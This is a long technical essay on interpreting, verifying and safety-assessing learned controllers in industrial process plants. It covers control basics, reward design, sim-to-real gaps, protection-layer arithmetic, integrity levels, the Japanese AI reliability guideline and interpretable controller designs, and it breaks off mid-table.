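# Interpreting and Verifying Learned Controllers in Industry, and What This Teaches About Overseeing General AI Systems

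## What learned controllers do in a plant, and what goes wrong

A learned controller is a control rule trained on data or in a simulator, whereas a conventional controller follows equations that an engineer wrote. Learned controllers are usually neural networks, which are mathematical functions with thousands or millions of numbers set by training. Chemical plants, refineries and factories used automatic control long before neural networks, and most of their control is still conventional. Learned controllers are mostly added to that older equipment, so anyone auditing one has to understand the older equipment too.

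### The control loop

Liquid flows into a tank from an upstream unit, at a rate the tank's operators can't choose, and flows out through a valve at the bottom. The operators want to keep the level at 2 metres, which is called the setpoint. A sensor measures the level, and a controller compares the measurement with the setpoint and moves the valve. This changes the level, and the cycle repeats with a new measurement. NIST's *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, lists the same parts: sensors, controller hardware, actuators (here the valve) and the signals between them, with disturbances (here the inflow) upsetting the process from outside. In closed loop, the controller acts directly on the plant, and its actions change its own next inputs. In advisory mode, a model only recommends actions, and a person decides and acts.

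The tank's level $h$ follows $A\,dh/dt = q_{in} - q_{out}$, where $A$ is the floor area and $q_{in}$ and $q_{out}$ are the inflow and outflow. With a floor of 2 square metres, one litre per second of excess inflow raises the level by 3 centimetres a minute. If the level starts at its setpoint, about 1 metre below the top of a 3-metre tank, and the valve does not respond, the tank overflows in about 33 minutes.

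The standard controller for this job is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which IEEE's *Industrial Process Control* describes as the most widely deployed algorithm for such loops. Writing the error as $e(t) = h(t) - 2$, it sets the valve opening to

$$u(t) = K_P\,e(t) + K_I\int_0^t e(s)\,ds + K_D\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

The proportional term opens the valve in proportion to how far the level is above the setpoint. The integral term keeps adjusting the valve as long as the level differs from the setpoint, and the derivative term responds to how fast the level is changing. Apart from the valve's own limits, the gains on these three terms determine everything the controller does.

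At each step, model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of the tank to predict the level over a coming window. It searches for the sequence of valve moves with the best predicted result within stated limits, applies the first move, and then repeats the calculation with a fresh measurement. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that PID control has no general guarantee of optimality, while the performance of MPC depends heavily on a model that can be hard to obtain.

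A real plant has far more than one loop. IEEE's *Industrial control* describes hundreds or thousands of PID loops in refining, chemicals and power generation. A distributed control system (DCS) spreads these loops over many field controllers and gives operators one place to see and set variables across the plant. Interlocks are separate from this system and force equipment into a safe state regardless of what the normal controller is doing. On the example tank, a second sensor high on the wall might shut the inlet at 2.8 metres. Engineers grade how reliably an interlock must work by safety integrity level (SIL).

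### Where a neural network fits

The most modest use of learning is to model the process. A network learns from data how the level responds to the valve and the inflow, and MPC uses it in place of hand-derived equations. The decision rule is still an explicit optimisation. Devarakonda and colleagues describe a study in which the researcher Oh compared three MPC schemes that used data-driven models with three controllers that learned their actions directly, across three process case studies. The MPC schemes used data more efficiently, and their costs varied less. The directly learned controllers coped better with complicated dynamics, such as those of a process that cycles.

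A network can also act in closed loop, taking in measurements and setting valve positions. The function it computes is called its policy. Often the policy makes higher-level decisions and leaves the valves to other controllers. In the ETA Research Factory, a test plant at the Technical University of Darmstadt, a learned controller sets how two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store run, updating its decision every 180 seconds. Conventional local controllers still handle the pumps and valves, and the plant's rule-based controller takes back control whenever a buffer tank's temperature leaves its permitted range (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026, *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*).

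Some networks estimate a quantity that no sensor measures. IEEE's *Control Systems* notes that most practical systems cannot measure every variable that matters and must infer some from the others. A typical example is concentration in a chemical reactor, which *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as hard to measure in real time. If the tank had no flow meter, a network could infer the inflow from the level and the valve position.

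Others recommend setpoints, such as whether a tank should stand at 2 metres tonight or at 1.7 because demand will fall. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes this layer as a good place for learning in well-understood plants, because proven low-level controllers keep the process stable while the learned part optimises for economic goals. Still others do predictive maintenance, using sensor data to forecast equipment failure and schedule repairs.

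These jobs differ widely in how quickly a mistake does damage. A planner reviews a maintenance forecast before anyone acts on it, whereas a valve command takes effect at the next time step. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, advises caution with AI that influences control directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It adds that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in such plants.

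### How reinforcement learning trains a policy

Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error. At each step the algorithm receives the state of the process (the level and the inflow), tries an action (a valve position) and gets a reward, a number whose formula the designer chooses. For the tank this might be minus the squared error, minus a small penalty for moving the valve. Training then adjusts the network to raise the expected value of $R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Early actions are close to random, and later ones must stay partly random, because the algorithm learns that an action is bad by trying it. On a real tank that would mean overflowing it, perhaps thousands of times. Training also takes a huge amount of data. Devarakonda and colleagues cite a game-playing system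 that trained on roughly 45,000 years' worth of play. So engineers normally train in a simulator. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) notes that detailed process models in chemical engineering are often so complex that even generating large amounts of simulated data takes too much computing time.

### Three questions for an auditor

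Interpretability is the degree to which people can work out what a trained policy does. For the tank, an auditor might ask whether the valve opens as the level rises, how sharply it opens, and whether the inflow reading makes any difference. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish whether a policy meets a requirement for every input in a stated range. For example, the requirement might be that the policy commands at least 90 per cent opening for every level above 2.8 metres and every inflow up to a stated maximum. Validation checks whether the controller does its job when connected to the actual tank.

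A good answer to one of these can coexist with a bad answer to another. A proof that the policy always commands an open valve is no help when the valve has jammed. The wording of the property matters too. Bloor and colleagues describe a common method for training under constraints, which keeps an expected total of violations below a threshold:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le \kappa$$

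Suppose the cost function assigns 1 to an overflow and $\kappa$ is 0.01. A policy then satisfies the constraint even if it overflows the tank in one run out of a hundred. Process plants usually need the limit to hold at every time step, both during and after training. According to the survey, the standard formulation does not ensure this.

The Darmstadt test shows why learned controllers need to be validated on the real plant. Lademann and colleagues compared a learned controller with a rule-based one over 90 simulated days, and then over 3 days on the physical heating network.

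| Measure | Simulation: rules | Simulation: learned | Plant: rules | Plant: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Mean run time of heat and power units (h) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

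In simulation the learned controller did better than the old rules on everything except run time, where longer is better because starts and stops wear the machines. On the plant it kept only its small advantage in emissions, and its temperature shortfall was three times that of the old rules. The trial lasted only three days and the two controllers started from different conditions, so the exact gaps are unreliable. Still, the plant results differed from the simulation even though the engineers had calibrated the simulator on plant data, and it had matched measured gas and electricity use to within about 6 per cent over a two-day check. Several of the simulator's fitted parameters were at the limits of their allowed ranges. An auditor should look for this, because it suggests that the fit was compensating for an error somewhere else.

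Bloor and colleagues explain why scoring a new policy on old plant records mostly fails as a substitute for a trial. The basic method weights each recorded run by how likely the new policy is to take the same actions, relative to the controller that produced the record. Most industrial controllers are deterministic, meaning they always take the same action in a given state. If the new policy would have acted differently at any point in a run, that run gets zero weight, so the records provide no information about the cases where the two controllers differ.

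### Kinds of failure

The most basic error is a response in the wrong direction, such as closing the outlet valve when the level rises. Training on plant records can produce this error because operators and PID controllers open the outlet when the level is high, so a wide-open valve coincides with a high level in the data. A network fitted carelessly to these records can learn that opening the valve raises the level, and an MPC scheme that relies on the network will then close the valve to bring the level down. The error may also occur in only one part of the range, in which case an average accuracy score would hide it.

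A network still returns an answer when its inputs fall outside the range of its training data, with no sign that the answer may be wrong. Reinforcement learning from historical records makes this problem worse. Bloor and colleagues explain that the algorithm must estimate how well actions missing from the records would perform. Some of those estimates are too optimistic by chance, and the search for the best action then picks those actions. One remedy, conservative Q-learning, deliberately lowers the estimated performance of actions missing from the data. This keeps the policy close to what past controllers did, which also limits how much it can improve on them.

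Sensor faults affect every controller, and the best-documented example involves a tank much like the one above, but without a learned controller. On the night of 10 December 2005, Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in England was filling with petrol. According to *Buncefield*, the official report by Britain's major-hazards regulator, the COMAH Competent Authority, the level gauge had been sticking on and off since August. It froze at 03:05 while the tank went on filling. All three of the tank's alarms depended on that gauge, so none sounded. An independent high-level switch should have shut the inlet, but it failed because it lacked the padlock that held its lever in the working position. The installers had apparently thought the padlock was an anti-tamper device. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents. More than 250,000 litres had escaped when the vapour exploded shortly after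 06:00, injuring over 40 people. A learned controller trained on healthy sensors would have received a steady, plausible level from that gauge and had no reason to act, so protection would still have depended on the independent switch.

Drift is slower. As pipes foul, catalysts lose activity and workers replace pumps, the plant becomes less like the one in the training data. Lademann and colleagues warn that engineers may have to adapt the simulator and retrain the controller repeatedly. Learning can also help with drift. Devarakonda and colleagues review a study that used reinforcement learning to retune PID controllers in a simulated reactor whose catalyst decayed and recovered. This cut a standard measure of accumulated error by more than 90 per cent compared with conventional tuning, but the result covers only changes the designers had thought to simulate.

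A reward can leave out something important or give it too little weight. The Darmstadt reward penalized switching machines on, but in simulation the policy still earned a better total reward than the old rules while the mean run time of the heat and power units fell from 15.6 hours to 4.4. The policy kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging, never started the second unit, and made no use of changing electricity prices, which were a large part of the reason for having storage. Lademann and colleagues attribute this to the reward weights, the discount factor, and the lack of price and demand forecasts among the inputs. When time steps are short, discounting greatly reduces the weight of rewards even a day away. A day contains 480 steps of 180 seconds, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ (an illustrative value) a saving made tomorrow counts for less than one per cent of the same saving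 made now.

### The incident record

Public records of physical accidents involving learned controllers are very sparse, and there seems to be no well-documented case of an injury, fire or explosion that investigators traced to a learned controller in a process plant. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, records that an industrial robot fatally injured a worker at an Indian car-parts plant in 2021, and another entry records a death in manufacturing in 2015. Neither is good evidence about learned control, since an industrial robot can kill while repeating a fixed programme. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026) describes how security researchers accidentally destroyed hardware while using the AI model Claude to help adapt an attack from one industrial controller to another, but Claude was not running a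 process.

Accidents involving conventional automation are much better documented than those involving learned controllers. ARIA (2015), a study based on the French government's database of industrial accidents, had enough detailed cases up to 2012 to analyse accidents that automated systems had caused or made worse. Nothing comparable exists for learned controllers. The OECD's monitor starts from news events, which language models then sort (*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*). A learned controller that spoils a batch or trips an interlock is unlikely to make the news, so the monitor will probably miss it.

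So the lack of reported accidents is weak evidence of safety. Even if plants had run learned controllers for 100 controller-years without an accident, and every accident would have come to light, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per 100 controller-years at 95 per cent confidence. Few controllers have run long enough to establish a lower limit, and those that have run usually had conventional safeguards as backup.

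### How far adoption has gone

Reinforcement learning for process control is still mainly studied in simulation. Bloor and colleagues find a "persistent gap" between simulated success and industrial use, and suspect that this is largely because the algorithms need so much data. They list some exceptions. One group trained a controller to imitate an existing PID controller, then refined it daily to control the acidity of real open-air algae ponds. Another trained a controller on historical records of a distillation column before fine-tuning it in operation. Another industrial case is a column at an ENEOS Materials plant in Japan. Devarakonda and colleagues describe several laboratory experiments, including one in which reinforcement learning tuned a PID controller on a tank system. It outperformed a commercial auto-tuner, but took 30 to 50 minutes, compared with about 10 for the commercial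 product.

Besides problems with data, the two reviews report that hard limits are difficult to guarantee and that many plant variables go unmeasured. Devarakonda and colleagues also see the policies' opacity as an obstacle to practical use. Lademann and colleagues expect operators to resist a controller that behaves differently from the rules they know, even when it performs well. PID loops and hand-written rules are also hard to beat because they are cheap, familiar and already tuned, and at Darmstadt they did better than learned control on the real plant. Bloor and colleagues think learning is more likely to succeed by augmenting classical control than by replacing it.

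The controllers described so far have a known list of inputs, a few outputs and, usually, a simpler controller to fall back on. A general AI system, such as a large language model or an agent built on one, handles many kinds of task and often has none of these. Which methods for auditing learned controllers would still work on such a system, and which depend on conditions found only in a plant?

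## Deciding how much safety may depend on the model

Before examining a learned controller's network, an auditor needs to study the plant to find out which accidents the controller could help cause, what else would stop each one, and how much of the protection would depend on the model. If none of the protection depends on the model, a model error mostly costs money, and the later checks can be lighter. If much of it does, it is often better to change the plant's design, because testing a network to the required standard may not be feasible.

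This step also produces the requirements that later steps test. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, describes the order that recent standards recommend. A safety engineer derives a high-level requirement from a risk analysis, and a control engineer turns it into a concrete limit, such as a maximum temperature. A specialist in formal methods then translates the limit into a property that software can check. A team that skips the risk analysis may prove a property that has no bearing on any accident.

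### Finding the hazards

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers and operators meet to go through the plant drawings section by section, combining guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and level. For "more level" in the example tank, they identify possible causes (a closed outlet valve, an unusually high inflow), the consequence (an overflow, and perhaps a fire) and the existing safeguards (a high-level alarm and the interlock at 2.8 metres). Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with components instead. Engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace the effects. For example, a level sensor can freeze, drift or drop to zero, and each fault makes the controller do something different.

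A learned controller adds entries to both lists, such as a response in the wrong direction or an input from outside the training range. Because nobody can list every way a network might err, a cautious team assumes at this stage that the network can command any valve position at any moment, and checks whether the other safeguards would be enough. With the outlet shut and one litre per second flowing in, the level takes about 27 minutes to climb from 2 metres to the interlock's trip point. At five litres per second it takes about 5 minutes. At that rate, an alarm at 2.5 metres would give the operator 2 minutes before the interlock acts and little more than 3 before the tank overflows, which is too little time to rely on a person to respond.

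### The arithmetic of protection layers

Layer-of-protection analysis puts rough numbers on the scenarios from the HAZOP. Suppose a control failure leaves the outlet shut once in ten years, or 0.1 times per year. The operator fails to respond to the alarm 1 time in 10, and the interlock fails 1 time in 100. An accident requires all three failures, so the expected frequency is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0001 \text{ accidents per year,}$$

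or one in 10,000 years.

Multiplying like this is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose instead that the operator's alarm and the interlock take their reading from the same gauge. Let $s$ be the probability that the gauge has failed when it is needed, and let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities that the operator and the interlock fail for other reasons. The probability that both protections fail is

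$$s + (1-s)\,a\,b$$

If the gauge accounts for half of the interlock's failures, $s$ is 0.005. Keeping the overall failure rates at 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 makes $a$ about 0.095 and $b$ about 0.005. The two protections then fail together about 0.55 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent if they were independent.

| What the safeguards share | Accidents per year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0001 |
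| A gauge that causes half of the interlock's failures | 0.00055 |
| A gauge that causes all of the interlock's failures | 0.001 |
| A gauge that also feeds the controller, and whose freezing starts every incident | 0.1 |

In the last case, the operator and the interlock provide no protection, and the tank overflows once every ten years. Buncefield came close to this because only the high-level switch was independent of the stuck gauge.

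Learned controllers can easily introduce such dependence. A single network that estimates an unmeasured quantity may feed the controller, the operator's display and an alarm. An operator who has watched the model perform well for a year may also check it less, in which case an estimate of 1 failure in 10 is too optimistic. The auditor should trace every layer back to its sensors, power supply and software, because a diagram may show separate boxes for devices that fail together.

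Engineers can run the same arithmetic backwards to decide how much risk reduction each layer must provide. If the company will tolerate this accident only once in 100,000 years, the independent layers fall short by a factor of 10. The engineers could close the gap with a better interlock that fails no more than 1 time in 1,000, or with another layer. They might also be tempted to use the model, for example a network that predicts overflows and shuts the inlet early. The functional safety standards, which cover protection that depends on equipment working correctly, govern how much credit they may claim for it.

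### Integrity levels and the limit on ordinary control

IEC 61508 is the general functional safety standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industries. Both grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). The level is based on the average probability of failure on demand if the function is needed no more than once a year, and on the rate of dangerous failures per hour if it is needed more often.

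| SIL | Probability of failure on demand (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

The example interlock is at the more reliable end of SIL 1. Closing the gap by improving only the interlock would mean raising it to the more reliable end of SIL 2.

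When a learned controller relies on the interlock to correct it, the risk of an accident depends on how often it places a demand on the interlock. Suppose the interlock develops hidden faults at a rate of 0.02 per year and technicians test it annually. A fault lasts half a year on average before a test reveals it, so the probability that the interlock is broken at any given moment is $0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.01$. If the controller drives the level to 2.8 metres once in ten years and nobody intervenes, the accident rate is about 0.001 per year. If it does so every month, almost any hidden fault will meet a demand before the next test, and the accident rate rises to nearly 0.02 per year. An auditor should therefore ask how often the controller trips the interlock, even if every trip has ended safely.

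IEC 61511 also limits what a plant may claim for its ordinary control system, unless the plant builds that system to the standard's requirements for safety equipment. The plant may claim that the system, as a protection layer, reduces risk by a factor of 10 at most. When the system's failure starts the accident, the analysis may not assume fewer than $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour, or about 0.09 per year. The 0.1 in the example is therefore close to the lowest figure the standard allows.

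These limits apply to the control system regardless of the logic it runs. A neural network inside the DCS can receive no more credit than a PID loop, however well it performs in tests, and may warrant less. It would take about 30 controller-years of operation without a failure to support a failure rate below 0.1 per year on operating experience alone.

### The Japanese procedure for setting a level

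The most detailed public procedure for carrying this allocation through to the model itself is in the *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), by Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes. The council, which brings together the industry ministry, labour ministry and fire agency, first published the guideline in November 2020 and revised it in March 2021. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field* lists the main changes, including a clearer account of how the procedure relates to HAZOP and FMEA, and seven practical examples from companies. The agency's covering notice to local authorities (2021) states that it is advice under Japan's fire-service law. The guideline covers errors of judgment by machine-learning software, but hardware faults,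 cyberattacks and operating procedures need separate treatment.

The procedure begins with quality in use, which is what the whole system must achieve for the people who rely on it. The team then derives external quality, which is what the model's output must be like for the system to succeed. Both have a safety side, called risk avoidance, and a productivity side, called performance. Internal quality concerns how developers build and maintain the model. Its eight headings include data coverage, the stability of the trained model and maintaining quality after launch.

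The team then sets an AI safety level (AISL) of 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1 for risk avoidance. To do this, it first decides whether the plant's safety systems need a SIL assessment, which they normally do if the equipment falls under the functional safety standards. The team can skip a new assessment if an existing risk study has confirmed that the plant is safe, for instance a HAZOP in which the model neither starts a dangerous scenario nor passes one on. It can also do so if independent safety systems of verified reliability keep the plant safe whatever the model outputs.

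If there is no SIL assessment, the team reads the level from a table. Its rows give the worst consequence of a wrong output, and its columns give how much people are involved before an output affects the plant.

| Worst consequence of an error | Output acts directly | Person confirms the model's decision | Model only informs a person's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, many serious injuries, or direct damage of at least 100 million yen | * | * | * |
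| Other injury needing treatment, or direct damage of at least 10 million yen | * | * | 0.2 |
| Scratches, or smaller direct damage | * | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| As above, but potential victims can easily avoid it | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An asterisk means the stakes are too high for the shortcut, and the team must either do a SIL assessment or change the design. The table always assumes that errors are frequent, so a vendor can't lower the level by reporting a low error rate. A vendor also can't set the level alone. The Liaison Council considers the plant owner's involvement essential, because the owner has to judge what an error would do in that plant.

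A SIL assessment shows how much of the required risk reduction would depend on the model. If the model would have to meet SIL 2 or higher, the guideline prohibits the design. The team must then change the system, for example by adding an independent interlock or giving people a larger part in decisions, and start again from the first question. The council based this prohibition on the state of international discussion in March 2021 and expected to revisit it. If the model would have to meet SIL 1, the level is AISL 1. If the model would not have to meet any SIL, the team returns to the table and uses 0.2 wherever it shows an asterisk.

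An external safety mechanism can lower a level from the table by one step, for example from 0.2 to 0.1. Such a mechanism is conventional hardware or software that monitors the model's output and corrects or blocks it, such as a rule that keeps recommended setpoints within a fixed range. It must run constantly, and its design must be based on a SIL assessment. An interlock does not qualify for this reduction, because it protects the plant without acting on the model's output. It is counted earlier, because it makes the worst consequence less severe, and the auditor should check that nobody has counted the same device in both places. A second network does not qualify either, because the council doubts that several networks provide real redundancy and treats a group of them working together as a single component.

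The AISL then determines how strictly developers must work. AISL 0.1 requires the first of three levels of internal quality, AISL 0.2 the second and AISL 1 the third. At the first level, developers prepare data for each major risk factor and for serious combinations of these factors. At the second, they must in principle pair the most important risk factors with every value of the other attributes. At the third, they must set a coverage criterion on engineering grounds and analyse risks with methods such as fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of causes.

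Meeting these requirements shows that the developers followed a demanding process, but not that the finished system fails less than 1 time in 10 when called on. The requirements also don't cover hardware. AISL 1 is therefore not equivalent to SIL 1, and the guideline states that a component can't be used as SIL 1 just because it satisfies AISL 1, since SIL 1 requires conformity with IEC 61508. An auditor who finds "AISL 1" in a vendor's file still needs separate evidence for any SIL claim.

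### An example: pipe wall thickness

The council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) includes a model by Yokogawa Electric that estimates how far corrosion has thinned a pipe, using inputs including flow, temperature and pressure. A second model uses this estimate to predict the thickness 30 days ahead. Engineers had previously measured thickness only at periodic inspections. Because corrosion sometimes speeds up between inspections, the plant replaced pipes before the end of their useful life. In a related case from the guideline, Yokogawa trained a model on measurements taken over two years at 20 points on the piping above a refinery's distillation column.

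For safety, quality in use means not overlooking a pipe that an engineer should measure. The matching external quality is to limit overestimates of wall thickness, which delay maintenance until the pipe leaks. For performance, the aim is to avoid unnecessary maintenance, so the team limits underestimates. An average accuracy score would combine the two kinds of error, so a model that always overestimates thickness by half a millimetre would score the same as one that always underestimates it by half a millimetre, even though only the first lets a pipe leak.

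The guideline lets each plant set the level. Its general version of this case assumes that nothing corrects the model's output and that no independent system prevents a leak. Because an engineer decides whether to measure the pipe, this version uses the column for models that only inform a person. If a leak could cause treatable injuries, the result is AISL 0.2 and the second level of internal quality. If a leak could kill someone, the plant needs a SIL assessment.

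That choice of column deserves scrutiny. If the model reports a thick wall and the engineer therefore leaves the pipe alone, nobody has checked the output in the case where an error is dangerous. The guideline addresses this problem for a model that screens photographs of pipes. When that model classes a pipe as needing no visual inspection, nobody looks at the pipe, so the guideline uses the column for outputs that act directly. Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC kept their inspection patrols running alongside a similar system. According to the council's summary, the classification would change if engineers stopped confirming the images graded "no problem".

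By the same reasoning, the thickness model belongs in the direct column once engineers measure only the pipes it flags. The plant would then need a SIL assessment if a leak could cause treatable injuries. It can avoid this by continuing to measure some pipes on a schedule, whatever the model predicts. Japan's high-pressure gas law already requires annual thickness measurements on the equipment it covers.

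### Standards and law in late 2026

The main functional safety standards still offer little guidance on trained networks. The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, mentions AI as a technique for correcting faults and recommends against it at SIL 2 and above. The responsible committee has been preparing a third edition. Fink and colleagues reported in 2025 that the second edition of IEC 61511, from 2016, does not consider neural networks for safety instrumented systems, the category that includes interlocks. The Japanese guideline handles this by classing machine learning as software in a general-purpose programming language, for which IEC 61511 refers users to IEC 61508. This tells an auditor which rules apply, but those rules assume that somebody specified the program's behaviour in advance.

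ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools for designing safety functions. It grades risk by the type of AI and by how much the AI's output affects the system. A developer may be able to show that a model is transparent and complete enough to meet the safety requirements if science already explains how inputs relate to outputs, but this is hard without such an explanation. TR 5469 also warns that a model that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour engineers tested.

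TR 5469 is a technical report, so it provides information but doesn't set requirements, as the certification company Nemko points out. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged in 2024, and the British catalogue still listed the ISO/IEC report as current in August 2026. Its planned successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements. The German standards body DIN describes the first part as a companion to the existing functional safety standards. The third part, on examples, was a committee draft when its ISO/IEC comment period closed in April 2026. Until the series is published, a supplier that claims to comply with TS 22440 is working from a draft.

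The EU Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) is binding law and is due to replace the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and machinery that contains such systems. Machines with self-evolving control must also stay within their defined task and movement space.

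A learned controller that only chooses economical setpoints does not ensure a safety function, so it would not require the outside assessment on that ground. A network that stops a machine when it detects a person might require it. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so manufacturers and assessors could disagree about whether the term covers a network whose weights stay fixed after training. A manufacturer that relies on fixed weights to fall outside the term should settle the question with the assessment body before selling the machine.

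### Does this confine AI to unimportant work?

One plant owner interviewed for the Japanese guideline objected that companies can entrust only non-critical equipment to AI, and that such equipment may not need inspecting. Practice in the nuclear industry partly supports this. Fukuhara's *Development of Pipe Wall Thinning Prediction Method Using AI* reports that AI is not yet used in the systems that directly operate, control or protect nuclear plants, though its use is growing in peripheral work such as piping design and preventive maintenance. Kawai, Onodera and colleagues have drafted a nuclear-plant version of the Japanese guideline that changes how the AISL is set, in *Development of basic concept of quality management of the use of AI/ML*.

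The Liaison Council replies that a model can do valuable work without being the main safeguard. The AISL depends on the damage an error could do after the other protections have acted, which can be small even when the task matters a great deal to the business. ENEOS and Preferred Networks, for example, set the strictest performance level for a model that recommends operating conditions, in order to keep production and energy efficiency above a set standard. Interlocks and limits on the recommended range can handle safety in such a system. A model can also make a plant safer even when the risk analysis assumes that it contributes nothing. For instance, leaks become less likely if the thickness model catches rapid corrosion between inspections.

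This reply is convincing for optimisation but less so for inspection, where much of the saving comes from dropping measurements that the safety case relies on. To drop them, the plant has to claim credit for the model, and the guideline caps that credit at SIL 1. So the objection is partly right, and some plants will give up real savings. Still, the cap does not seem excessive, because supporting a miss rate below 1 in 100 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 independent tests on dangerous cases, such as pipes that were corroding fast, with no misses. A well-maintained plant has few such cases.

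## Choosing a controller whose rules can be read

Reading a controller's rules can reveal errors that would take hundreds of sampled tests to find. A PID controller for the example tank has three gains, and the sign of $K_P$ determines whether its proportional term opens or closes the valve as the level rises. A free-form network with the level and the inflow as inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units has 4,417 adjustable numbers, none of which means much on its own. An auditor can still probe such a network with attribution methods or prove limits on its output, but must repeat the work after every retraining.

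Engineers can reduce this work by restricting what training may change, and their choice of restriction determines what an auditor reads. They can let training set only the numbers in an existing recipe or PID loop, start the network as an exact copy of a known control law, search only among short formulas, or replace the network with a decision tree that imitates it.

### Letting training set only the numbers

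Batch plants often follow a recipe, a fixed series of steps such as filling a tank to a certain level, holding it there for a certain time and emptying it. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia keep the steps and use reinforcement learning to choose the numbers in them. Their recipe for a simulated polymerisation reactor has three phases and 14 numbers, including feed rates, temperature setpoints and controller gains. Before each phase, a network takes the reactor's state and outputs the numbers for that phase.

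An operator can read the plan for a phase before it starts and compare every number with an approved range. But the network that produces the numbers is still opaque, and numbers that are acceptable separately can be dangerous in combination. For example, a fast feed at a low temperature lets unreacted monomer build up, which may later react all at once. After retraining, the plan is as readable as before, but the auditor has to check the new combinations.

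Brandner and Lucia also trained 288 networks that controlled the feed and cooling directly. Only 58 finished all 50 test batches, and the best of those broke a constraint in 1.54 per cent of the states it passed through. The recipe controllers broke no constraints, and on average they finished a batch more than an hour sooner than a manually tuned recipe. Nonlinear MPC with an exact model of the reactor was faster still. However, 50 batches without a violation are consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a violation rate of up to about 6 per cent of batches.

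Control-informed reinforcement learning applies the same idea to PID loops. The network outputs the PID gains at every time step, and the ordinary PID equation turns them into an action. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a simulated reactor with two loops, one for product concentration and one for volume. Each controller's score was its total reward, where closer to zero is better. On a schedule that included one setpoint outside the training range, the adaptive PID controller scored −1.33, a PID controller with fixed gains −1.77, and a network that chose actions directly −2.08. The study did not include MPC. Bloor and colleagues call the benefit over fixed gains marginal and suggest that they may have tuned the fixed gains too closely to the training setpoints.

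Here the auditor can log the gains and check that they stay within bounds. Every action remains a response to a measured error, even after more training. But bounds on the gains do not guarantee stability, because a loop that is stable under each fixed set of gains can become unstable when the gains keep changing.

### Starting from a known control law

When MPC uses a linear model, linear limits and a quadratic cost, engineers can solve it in advance for every state. The solution divides the possible states into regions, each with its own linear formula. For the tank, the valve opening might rise in proportion to the level in one region and stay at 100 per cent in another.

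Braniff and Tian (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)*, build a network that reproduces such a solution exactly. Its first three layers find the region that contains the current state, and the last two apply that region's formula. They then add a small trainable network to each region, with starting weights that cancel out so that it outputs zero until training changes them. Because the controller already works reasonably well before training, they leave out the random exploration that reinforcement learning normally needs.

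One test of the YANN controller used a simulated reactor that can run away above 480 K. The controller never exceeded that limit in 50 training episodes, while two runs of a standard algorithm did, one of them once and the other nine times. Training reduced the average cost over ten test episodes from 94.32 to 92.22, or about 2 per cent, and made four of the ten slightly worse. Nearly all of the performance came from the linear law, to which the designers had added 3,416 trainable numbers. In a second test, on a pendulum, the average cost fell from 271 to 26, almost entirely because training improved control from two starting positions that the linear law handled badly. An auditor should ask for this comparison of results before and after training, because where training gains only 2 per cent, the plant may do better to run the original law.

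*Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks* (Braniff and Tian, 2026) compares the method with nonlinear MPC and standard learning algorithms on three more simulated processes. The table gives total costs, so lower is better.

| Process | Nonlinear MPC | YANN | Best standard algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
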